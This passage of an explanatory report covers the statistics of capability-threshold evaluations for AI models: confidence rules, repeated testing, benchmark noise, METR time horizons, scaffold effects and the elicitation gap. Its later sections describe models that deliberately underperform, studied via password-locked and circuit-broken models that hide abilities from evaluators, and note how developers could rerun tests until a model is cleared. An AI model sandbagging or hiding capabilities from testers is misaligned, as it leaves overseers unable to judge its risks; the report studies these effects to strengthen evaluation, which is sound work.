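A bigger test makes this mistake more likely. With 100 tasks, a model with an expected score of 42% has a 46% chance of being cleared under the upper-bound rule. The chance rises to 94% with 400 tasks and to over 99.9% with 1,000. Noise in a small test sometimes keeps the model from being cleared, and a larger test has less noise.

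A result with L above T is therefore a good reason to apply safeguards even if the testers used clumsy prompts, since better prompts would only raise the score. A result with U below T is a good reason to clear the model only if the testers also have grounds to think that U + g is below T. For the first model, the elicitation gap g would have to be less than 4 points.

METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities discusses what could count as such grounds. If a team at the developer works on elicitation for a month and can't draw out much greater capabilities, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress with AI agents may make improvements much easier later. Test runs can't provide this kind of evidence about g, however many are done, but it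 is much weaker than 95% confidence.

The argument for L has an exception, because some scores overstate what a model can do. A model may have seen the tasks and their answers in training, or it may cheat, for example by looking up the answers online. Suppose a model has memorised 30 of the 100 tasks and can solve 45% of the rest. It will solve about 62, which gives a lower bound of 54%. But it will solve only 45% of the tasks an attacker brings, which it hasn't memorised, so g is negative and L is too high.

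Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. The guidance also warns that testers can overfit during elicitation by tuning their prompts so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects the model's general ability. For this reason, METR has testers do their elicitation on a separate set of development tasks. It also has them check whether success rates fall as tasks get harder. A model that does poorly on tasks that take a few minutes but fairly well on tasks that take a month should raise suspicion.

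Of the two kinds of systematic error, memorisation leads to unnecessary safeguards and poor elicitation leads to a false clearance. Developers have more reason to look for memorisation, because they have to pay for the safeguards.

### Repeating a test until it passes

Under the upper-bound rule, a developer whose U is slightly above T will want to test again. METR's protocol permits this when a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the 95% interval after one run of each task includes the threshold. The developer must then either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below it, with a correction for early stopping.

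How much the extra runs help depends on what the interval covers. In the earlier example, 100 tasks have a standard error of 4.9 points after one run each and 4.0 points after unlimited runs. To be cleared, the model must score below about 42% with one run per task, or below about 43.4% with unlimited runs. More runs will never clear a model whose score settles at 46%, so its developer has to add new tasks or accept the safeguards. If the developer instead computes an interval for benchmark accuracy, which ignores the draw of tasks, enough repetition will clear any model that scores below 50% on those particular tasks.

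Early stopping needs a correction because each look at the results is another chance to clear the model by luck. Suppose a model's expected score is exactly at the 50% threshold, and the developer keeps adding batches of 100 new tasks until U falls below the threshold. The chance of a wrong clearance is 5% with one look. With two looks it is 5% + 5% minus the 2% chance that both would clear the model, or 8%. With five looks it is about 13%. If the developer can continue indefinitely, it approaches 100%, because the score will eventually drift far enough below 50% by chance. The added errors are all wrong clearances, because the developer stops after a favourable result and continues after an unfavourable one.

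Repeated runs of the same tasks also have this problem. It is smaller if the interval also accounts for which tasks were sampled, because the error from task sampling is the same at every look.

The simplest correction is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. For five looks, each bound must hold at 99%, which takes 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.645. At the first look, with 100 tasks, a model could then be cleared with at most 38 solved instead of 41. This is stricter than necessary because later looks reuse the earlier data. Pocock's method, which comes from medical trials, accounts for this overlap and needs 2.12 standard errors, which allows at most 39 solved tasks.

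A developer who discards earlier results does more damage. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 14 tests, the chance exceeds 50%. If the developer publishes only the last test, its confidence interval will look normal.

Rerunning only some of the tasks can shift a score even if the developer discards no results. Suppose the second model has an expected score of 55% and a run-to-run variance of 0.08, which equals the chance that it solves a randomly chosen task on one run and fails it on the next. If the developer reruns only the solved tasks to confirm them, and counts only those the model solves again, the score will fall to 47% on average. If the developer reruns only the failed tasks and counts any success, the score will rise to 63% on average. Rerunning all the tasks and averaging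 the results avoids both errors.

METR also averages over runs instead of basing a threshold on whether a model succeeds at least once, partly because an at-least-once result has high variance and makes it easier to rerun the test until the desired answer appears. A rerun might also put the same model in a lower risk class, which would make the evaluation less trustworthy. METR accepts that a 10% success rate could be dangerous for some tasks, such as building a bioweapon, but most of its tasks are routine ones that an autonomous model would have to do reliably. For tasks like the bioweapon, it would consider giving the model ten times the budget and letting the model decide how to divide it among attempts.

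METR requires only 95% confidence, although it gives a lifetime risk of catastrophe below 1% as an example of what a lab might tolerate. One reason is that a model that slips through by chance is probably only just over the threshold. The table of the three rules supports this, since the upper-bound rule clears a model 4% of the time if its expected score is 50%, but only 0.3% of the time if it is 55%. METR also thinks most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place, so going from 95% to 99% wouldn't add much. It says that capabilities with a high chance of catastrophe may call for much more than 95%, however.

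This reasoning works for noise but not for the elicitation gap, because a model with an expected score of 42% would be equally likely to get clearance whether its reachable capability was 52% or 80%. METR accounts for elicitation by adjusting the score separately.

### NIST's draft guidance

Of these rules, only the point rule can be used if the evaluator doesn't report the uncertainty, and NIST observes that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial public draft of AI 800-2, NIST's voluntary guidance on the subject, and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its own guidance, which builds on AI 800-2 and still linked to the initial draft.

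According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and not treat scores as absolute measures. It also advises them to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes parts of the draft, which covers both within-task and between-task variance. The draft cautions that the analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format or the model's environment, and that changes in these "may introduce random or systematic variations". An evaluator can therefore follow the recommendation on intervals and still publish an interval that leaves out the elicitation gap, as long as the report names the factors the analysis didn't cover.

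The Princeton researchers recommend that the final version call for running each task several times (they use five runs) and deliberately varying the prompts and the environment, so that evaluators measure these effects instead of just mentioning them. For a threshold decision, that would at least show how much a score depends on the setup. But rewording a prompt without changing its meaning tests robustness, whereas a determined attacker would look for the wording, tools and training that work best.

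The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators who want to measure the upper end of a model's ability may need to adjust the prompts over several rounds, and should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could use this record to judge whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

The Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. If an evaluator reports 55%, with bounds of 46.8% and 63.2%, and the policy does not specify which rule to use, a developer who applies the lower-bound rule and a regulator who applies the upper-bound rule will reach opposite decisions.

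## Measurements of noise in benchmark scores

The variances used so far for the hacking test, 0.16 between tasks and 0.08 between runs, are invented. Researchers have estimated real variances for several tests from the evaluations' own data, so they can say how large the noise is and how much of it more runs would remove.

### Five runs on 99 coding problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, gave 16 language models the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Each model tried each problem five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's software judged the code. They dropped one problem because five requests for it returned nothing, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 results.

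A tester might treat five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results and compute an ordinary confidence interval. For a typical model, that interval was about half as wide as it should have been for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on the same 99 problems. It was too wide in the second case because the formula treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. The table shows the width of each 95% interval, in points, for three of the models under the more detailed prompt.

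| Model | Score | 495 results pooled | New problems | Same 99 problems | Most that reruns can narrow the interval for new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 | 23% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 2% |

In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled interval contained the expected score only 60% to 72% of the time.

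Zhou and colleagues ordered the 16 models by score and used correct intervals to compare each with its neighbour on the same resampled problems. They couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level, and the top three models were among those they couldn't separate. GPT-4.1 scored 0.6 points more than its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, but the estimated probability that it was really better was 57%. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between a score and a threshold. The interval for GPT-4.1 extends about 9 points either side of its score, so it would contain any threshold between about 51% and 68%.

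The last column of the table follows from the variance formula. Because reruns shrink only the run-to-run part, they can reduce the variance of a one-run score by a factor of at most 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. It ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across the 14 models with consistent settings, with a median of 1.34. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so reruns could narrow the intervals by 2% to 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Five runs are enough to narrow the median model's interval by about 11%. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of problems, so a sixth run could change little. A 14% reduction would shrink the 8-point guard band in the hacking example to about 7 points.

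Reruns may still be the best use of a budget if new tasks are expensive. If writing and checking a task costs c_task, and one run costs c_run, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

K* = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_task/c_run))

On the LeetCode problems, a second run becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. For the hacking test, which has a variance ratio of 0.5, a task that costs 100 times as much as a run would justify about seven runs. The exact number of runs has little effect on the width of the interval. If problems cost ten times as much as the developer assumed, 16 runs would be ideal, but stopping at five would make the interval only 1.3% wider.

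Two or three runs are enough to estimate the variances roughly. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half the problems and checked it on the other half, their estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. That error is large given that the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1, but the estimates are usually accurate enough for a developer to decide whether to spend money on runs or on tasks.

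These numbers come from short Python problems at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many testers use. The ceiling would probably be higher at higher temperatures, where a model's answers vary more, or on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also say that tests in which a model uses tools over many turns need separate measurement, and most hacking tests are of that kind.

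### Noise in the difference between two models

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but for the noise in the *difference* between two models' scores. Wang calls σ_w² prediction noise and σ_b² data noise, and finds across more than 100,000 pairs of models that prediction noise is typically larger, so averaging over runs can make a test much more sensitive.

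Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and the difference between them hardly changes. For models A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance term removes much of the between-task variance but can't remove run-to-run variance, because random variation in one model's answers is independent of random variation in the other's.

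For MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from variation in the models' answers. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing models on the same questions and averaging over runs therefore makes much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that score near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in a simple comparison, but only by 2 to 4 points when both methods are used.

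A capability threshold is a fixed number that doesn't vary with question difficulty, so there is no covariance to subtract, and the full between-task variance stays in the comparison. A developer can use Wang's method to test whether a new model is better than one the developer has already cleared, but not whether the new model scores below 50%.

Wang's data also imply how large each part is for a single score. If a model's overall score is p, its chance of success on each question follows roughly a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most questions near 0 or 1. Under that distribution,

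σ_b² = σ_w² = p(1 − p)/2

If two models have the same chance of success on every question, the between-task parts of the variance cancel in the difference between their scores, and the run-to-run parts add up to p(1 − p). This explains a rule of thumb that Wang found to hold on most tests: with one run per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as that of one model's score. For a single score, unlimited reruns would remove half the variance and narrow the interval by 29%. In the LeetCode data, the median model's run-to-run share of the variance was only about a quarter.

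Temperature probably explains part of the gap between a half and a quarter. Wang's finding holds for temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but total noise was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore mostly replaces noise that reruns could average out with data noise, which reruns can't remove. Repeated scores agree more closely, but a score from one run is no better as an estimate for new tasks.

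Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers and did not correct for clusters of related questions. The Beta distribution also fits poorly when models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test.

### Three runs in a model report

*Jais 3* (2026), the Jais Team's report on six language models for Arabic, measures noise the way developers ordinarily do. The team ran each model three times on each benchmark, changing only the random seed, and reported the standard deviation of the three scores. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point.

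The largest spread was on AA-LCR-Ar, which has 100 questions about long documents. The standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. It averaged 1.3 on AraDiCE-Culture, which has 180 questions, and 0.2 or less on ArabicMMLU, which has more than 14,000. The number of questions alone could explain most of this difference. ArabicMMLU has about 145 times as many questions as AA-LCR-Ar, and dividing 3.1 by the square root of 145 gives 0.26.

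The figure of "less than a point" understates the uncertainty of the scores, because changing the seed changes only the model's answers and not the questions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on AraDiCE-Culture with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. With 180 questions, the ordinary standard error of that score is 2.5 points for one run and about 2.4 for the average of three. A developer who set a margin at twice the reported standard deviation would have 1.3 points, while two standard errors for new questions come to almost 5.

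Wang makes the same objection to Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. Its published confidence intervals account only for noise between runs, so they apply only to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the run-to-run noise. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from three runs can easily be from a sixth of the true value to twice the true value. Wang recommends computing the variance of the answers to each question and then averaging over the questions, which requires the results for each question but no extra runs. In Wang's example, with five runs of 100 questions and a 50% chance of success on each, the estimate from the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

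### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tests of AI agents have far fewer tasks than ArabicMMLU, and METR converts the results to a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a task much faster than a human would.

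METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives a figure of around eight runs. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

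log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The equation has the same form as NIST's mixed model, with log h measuring the agent's ability and log t the task's difficulty.

METR computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and refits the curve to the resampled data. It repeats this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Because the tasks and families vary between repetitions, the interval reflects chance in the choice of tasks, which the Jais team's standard deviations leave out.

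Most of the noise probably comes from the choice of tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its average on these tasks is about 50%, the total variance is about 0.25. Only the mixed third varies between runs, so run-to-run variance can be at most a third of 0.25, or about 0.083. Unlimited reruns would therefore narrow a confidence interval for this group of tasks by at most 18%.

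In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The models had not changed, so the new estimates showed the effect of task choice directly. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new values were generally within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that those intervals, though wide, were about right.

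### Too few long tasks

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put this point, the model's time horizon, at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks left for finding where it would begin to fail. METR's David Rein stressed that the staff are not exaggerating when they call the estimate extremely noisy.

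In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long.

Five tasks give a very imprecise estimate of a success rate. If a model solved three of them, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 15% to 95%. Repeating the tasks doesn't help much. If results are as consistent between runs as GPT-5's were near its own horizon, six runs of five tasks give no more information than about seven independent results. METR can give an interval only because the curve also uses the shorter tasks. But when a model solves nearly all of those, the position of the 50% point depends on the few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

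The upper limit is more than six times the lower one. That gap equals about eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a policy set a 24-hour horizon as its threshold, Mythos Preview would exceed it under the upper-bound rule but not under the lower-bound rule.

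Even this interval may be too narrow. A bootstrap can only redraw tasks that are in the suite, and five tasks are too few to estimate how much 16-hour tasks vary. Qiu's resampling had the same problem, with only ten maths templates to draw on. When METR added Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

The interval also depends on the curve fitted to the data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve predicted held-out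 results better than METR's, and resampling tasks under METR's curve would not have revealed this flat stretch.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues on public models' ability to speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. These tasks should make it easier to see where a strong model begins to fail. But paying several professionals to finish a task costs more the longer it is, and an estimate of its length can be wrong. If METR overestimated the length of every task by 30%, every horizon would be 30% too high, and the confidence interval would not reflect the error, even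 with more runs or more tasks with the same error.

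## Controlled experiments on the elicitation gap

To measure the elicitation gap, g, researchers keep the model and tasks fixed and change the prompts, tools or fine-tuning. If the model solves more tasks with a second setup, the first setup left some of the model's ability unused. The difference in scores is an estimate of only part of g, because a third setup might do better.

### METR's ladder of GPT-4 agents

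METR's 2024 protocol suggests a safety margin for gains from later post-training, which is any work on a model after its main training run. The same year, METR ran an experiment to estimate the size of these gains.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, from repairing a broken server to answering hard science questions. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight, while hacking had only two tasks and 2% of the weight. An agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task, which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so more tokens would probably not have helped.

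METR then built a ladder of six GPT-4 agents, each with better post-training or better software than the one before. These are the bottom rung, the best result from OpenAI's own post-training, and the top rung:

| Model | Agent software | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, no post-training | Basic: a command line and Python, plus an example in the prompt of how an agent behaves | 5 ± 2% |
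| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | More tools and better prompts; at each step a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picks the best of eight proposed actions | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added with METR's best software. A developer who tests a model straight after its main training run could therefore miss most of what it can do. METR concluded that models need fine-tuning for instruction following and basic agent skills before evaluation.

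METR's own improvements added only 8 points despite considerable effort, which METR took as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to get once a model has had competent fine-tuning. It is easier to lower performance by using a worse agent. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model.

The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. The ± figures are 95% limits that METR computed by resampling tasks. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gain would be 8 ± √(6² + 6²), or 8 ± 8.5 points, so a true gain anywhere from zero to about 16 points would fit the data. The agents tried the same tasks, which should narrow that range. But METR resampled individual tasks rather than whole task families, so the limits on each score may be too narrow. The sampling noise in this estimate of g is as large as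 the estimate itself. A 12-point margin would be more than enough if the true gain were 2 points, but too small if it were 15.

METR also gave reasons why its figures could be too high or too low. They might be too high because it chose tasks that these agents had some chance of solving. For some task families, it first checked whether a GPT-4 Turbo agent ever succeeded. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard show no difference between agents, so leaving them out makes every gap between agents look bigger. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which may have made the starting score too low.

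On the other hand, the tasks weren't especially dangerous. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 for work like answering questions, and there may be more room for easy gains on skills OpenAI had not worked on. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, whereas someone who stole the weights could change anything about the model. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. It expected substantial room for improvement to remain, so 38% is not an estimate of reachable capability.

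### Newer models in different scaffolds

Most later experiments vary only the agent software, which developers call a scaffold or a harness, and some find very large differences. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The better scaffold used more computation and had prompts written for this kind of problem, so some of the 29-point gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard, where replacing SWE-Agent, a programming scaffold, with the general-purpose HAL Generalist lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%.

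METR found almost no difference between good scaffolds. Users had wondered whether METR's time horizons were too low because it didn't use Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate.

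METR suggests that people mostly check in on Claude Code and Codex as they use them, whereas the agent works alone on METR's tasks. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. The experiment is good evidence that METR's choice of scaffold didn't lower these two models' scores much. It is weaker evidence about g as a whole, because none of the setups included fine-tuning the model for the tasks, which an attacker with the weights could do.

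In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The experiment tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model tried every question three times in each of three scaffolds. One, ReAct, alternates between thinking and acting. Another splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before using any tools.

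On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures count crashed runs as failures. A software fault stopped many of the Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds, and excluding those runs doubles the gap to 28 points for Opus and raises it to 22 for Sonnet. Excluding them may overstate the gap if the fault occurred mainly on hard questions. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off and gave ReAct a different set of tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the planning structure. This matters less for setting a capability margin, since tools are also part of elicitation.

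Starace's measure is biased upward because noise tends to raise the highest of the three scores and lower the lowest. Any search for the best setup has a similar bias. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 5 points, the gap between highest and lowest would still average 8.5 points. The bias is smaller when all three answer the same questions, as they did here, but it doesn't disappear. The gap also can't be negative, so a confidence interval that just excludes zero, as GPT-5.5's does, is weak evidence of a real difference between scaffolds.

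The problem is worse in small experiments. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point swing for GPT-4o between two scaffolds on a customer-service test. The test had 15 tasks with one run each, and GPT-4o solved ten with one scaffold and six with the other. Even if no task went the other way, only four results changed, and chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. Testers can avoid the bias by choosing the setup on separate development tasks, as METR's protocol requires. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, does this when it estimates the gain from picking a separate harness for each model.

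It is unclear whether the gap shrinks as models improve, which would let developers use smaller margins over time. Starace predicted that it would but found no consistent pattern. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, had the largest gap on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus gained more than Sonnet from the planning scaffolds when crashed runs were excluded. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses under one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relation under another (+0.16).

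*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range between AI models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Someone choosing a model for a job can therefore reasonably consider the model first. But if models ranged over 70 points, harnesses would still range over 13, which is more than the margin in the hacking example. The calculation also gives each harness a single effect for all models, so a harness that raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10 would appear to make no difference. *MedicalHarness* (2026) avoids this by counting such interactions as part of the harness's share of the variation.

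### Models with a known ceiling

All these experiments compare one setup with another, and nobody knows what the best possible setup would score. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They fine-tuned a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code like Pythia-1B whenever the password was missing.

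The score with the password is the ceiling. Other testers then try to reach it without the password, and their success is the share of the gap they recover:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks when locked and 60% with the password. If testers raise the locked model's score to 56%, they have recovered 36 of the 40 points, or 90%, and the remaining elicitation gap is 4 points. Much of this research uses locked models as stand-ins for models that deliberately underperform, but the calculation is the same whatever the cause of the underperformance.

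Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programs and mathematical solutions. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. Testers may therefore be able to bring out a hazardous skill by fine-tuning on harmless examples.

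The results were worse when Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model whose solutions were often wrong. The locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its ceiling, however many examples it saw. The researchers point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude. On a task that involved explaining the mistake in some code, even good reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

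If testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at it that a model imitating Pythia almost never produced a correct solution to reward, and a model locked into random output learned nothing.

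These failures matter most for the strongest models. If a model is better than any available expert at some task, testers may have no good demonstrations to train it on. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable in that case.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of techniques on locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, could not. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it. They also made a model harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking to the password lock. Circuit-breaking is training that scrambles the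 model's internal processing, in this case whenever the password is missing.

Le and colleagues repeated the comparison with eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a new form of steering. Older methods add a fixed amount to the model's internal state. Their method, reference-grafting, finds the direction in which the locked and unlocked states differ and sets the locked model's position along it to the unlocked value. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way to that value, then rose steeply, which may explain why smaller shifts had failed.

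| Technique | Share of the gap recovered, ordinary lock | Share recovered, with circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% | At most 19% |
| Reference-grafting | 94% to 101% | −11% |
| Setting the position to zero | 6% to 101% | At most 19% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% to 3% | Not tested |

The last column shows the risk of relying on agreement between several techniques. The circuit-broken model still had the ability, scoring within 4 points of the original model when given the password. But a tester who tried fine-tuning and two kinds of steering would have seen only low scores and might have concluded that there was little ability left to find.

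The choice of measure can also hide a failure. Le and colleagues used grafting on the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter's team had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they measured only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35%. An attacker needs coherent instructions, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

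Grafting also relies on information that a real tester would lack. It derives the direction from a few pairs of locked and unlocked answers, and getting the unlocked ones requires the password. A direction learned from school science questions recovered about 90% of a hidden ability to answer questions on hazardous subjects, compared with about 28% when the password was not used at all. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also used information a tester would lack in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They recovered suppressed accuracy by switching off a small share of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between words), which lowered normal accuracy by at most 1.25 points, but they found the right heads by comparing the model's honest and suppressed states.

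### What each design can say about a real model

Scaffold experiments measure gaps that arose naturally in models people use, but they give only a lower bound on g. Experiments with locked models show how much of a gap a technique closes, but the experimenters' training determines the size of that gap. In Le's eleven models, the gap was 77 to 98 points, far larger than METR found with GPT-4, because the training drove the locked scores down to near chance.

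Testers cannot use these recovery rates to work out how much of a real model's elicitation gap remains, because their data don't show which experimental model it resembles. Suppose fine-tuning raises the real model's score by 8 points. If the model resembles the locked models, where fine-tuning recovers 95% of the gap, the full gap is 8/0.95 = 8.4 points and only 0.4 remain. If it resembles the circuit-broken model, where fine-tuning recovers at most 19%, the full gap is at least 8/0.19 = 42 points and at least 34 remain.

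Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a natural gap might be harder to close than the one they created. A password is a simple switch, while real models may fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons. They had also trained their models to do the task well before locking them, so the good behaviour was easy to recover. To test whether locks added by fine-tuning are unusually easy to remove, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models still worked, but took two to four times as many examples. This is somewhat reassuring, though the models had only 18 million parameters.

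The ceiling in these experiments is what the model can do with the right prompt, which is also lower than reachable capability as defined here. An attacker might add tools, write a better scaffold or teach the model something new, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that their method doesn't measure those gains. A technique that recovers 100% of a locked ability has reached the password score, which may be well below c.

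### Compute-equivalent gain

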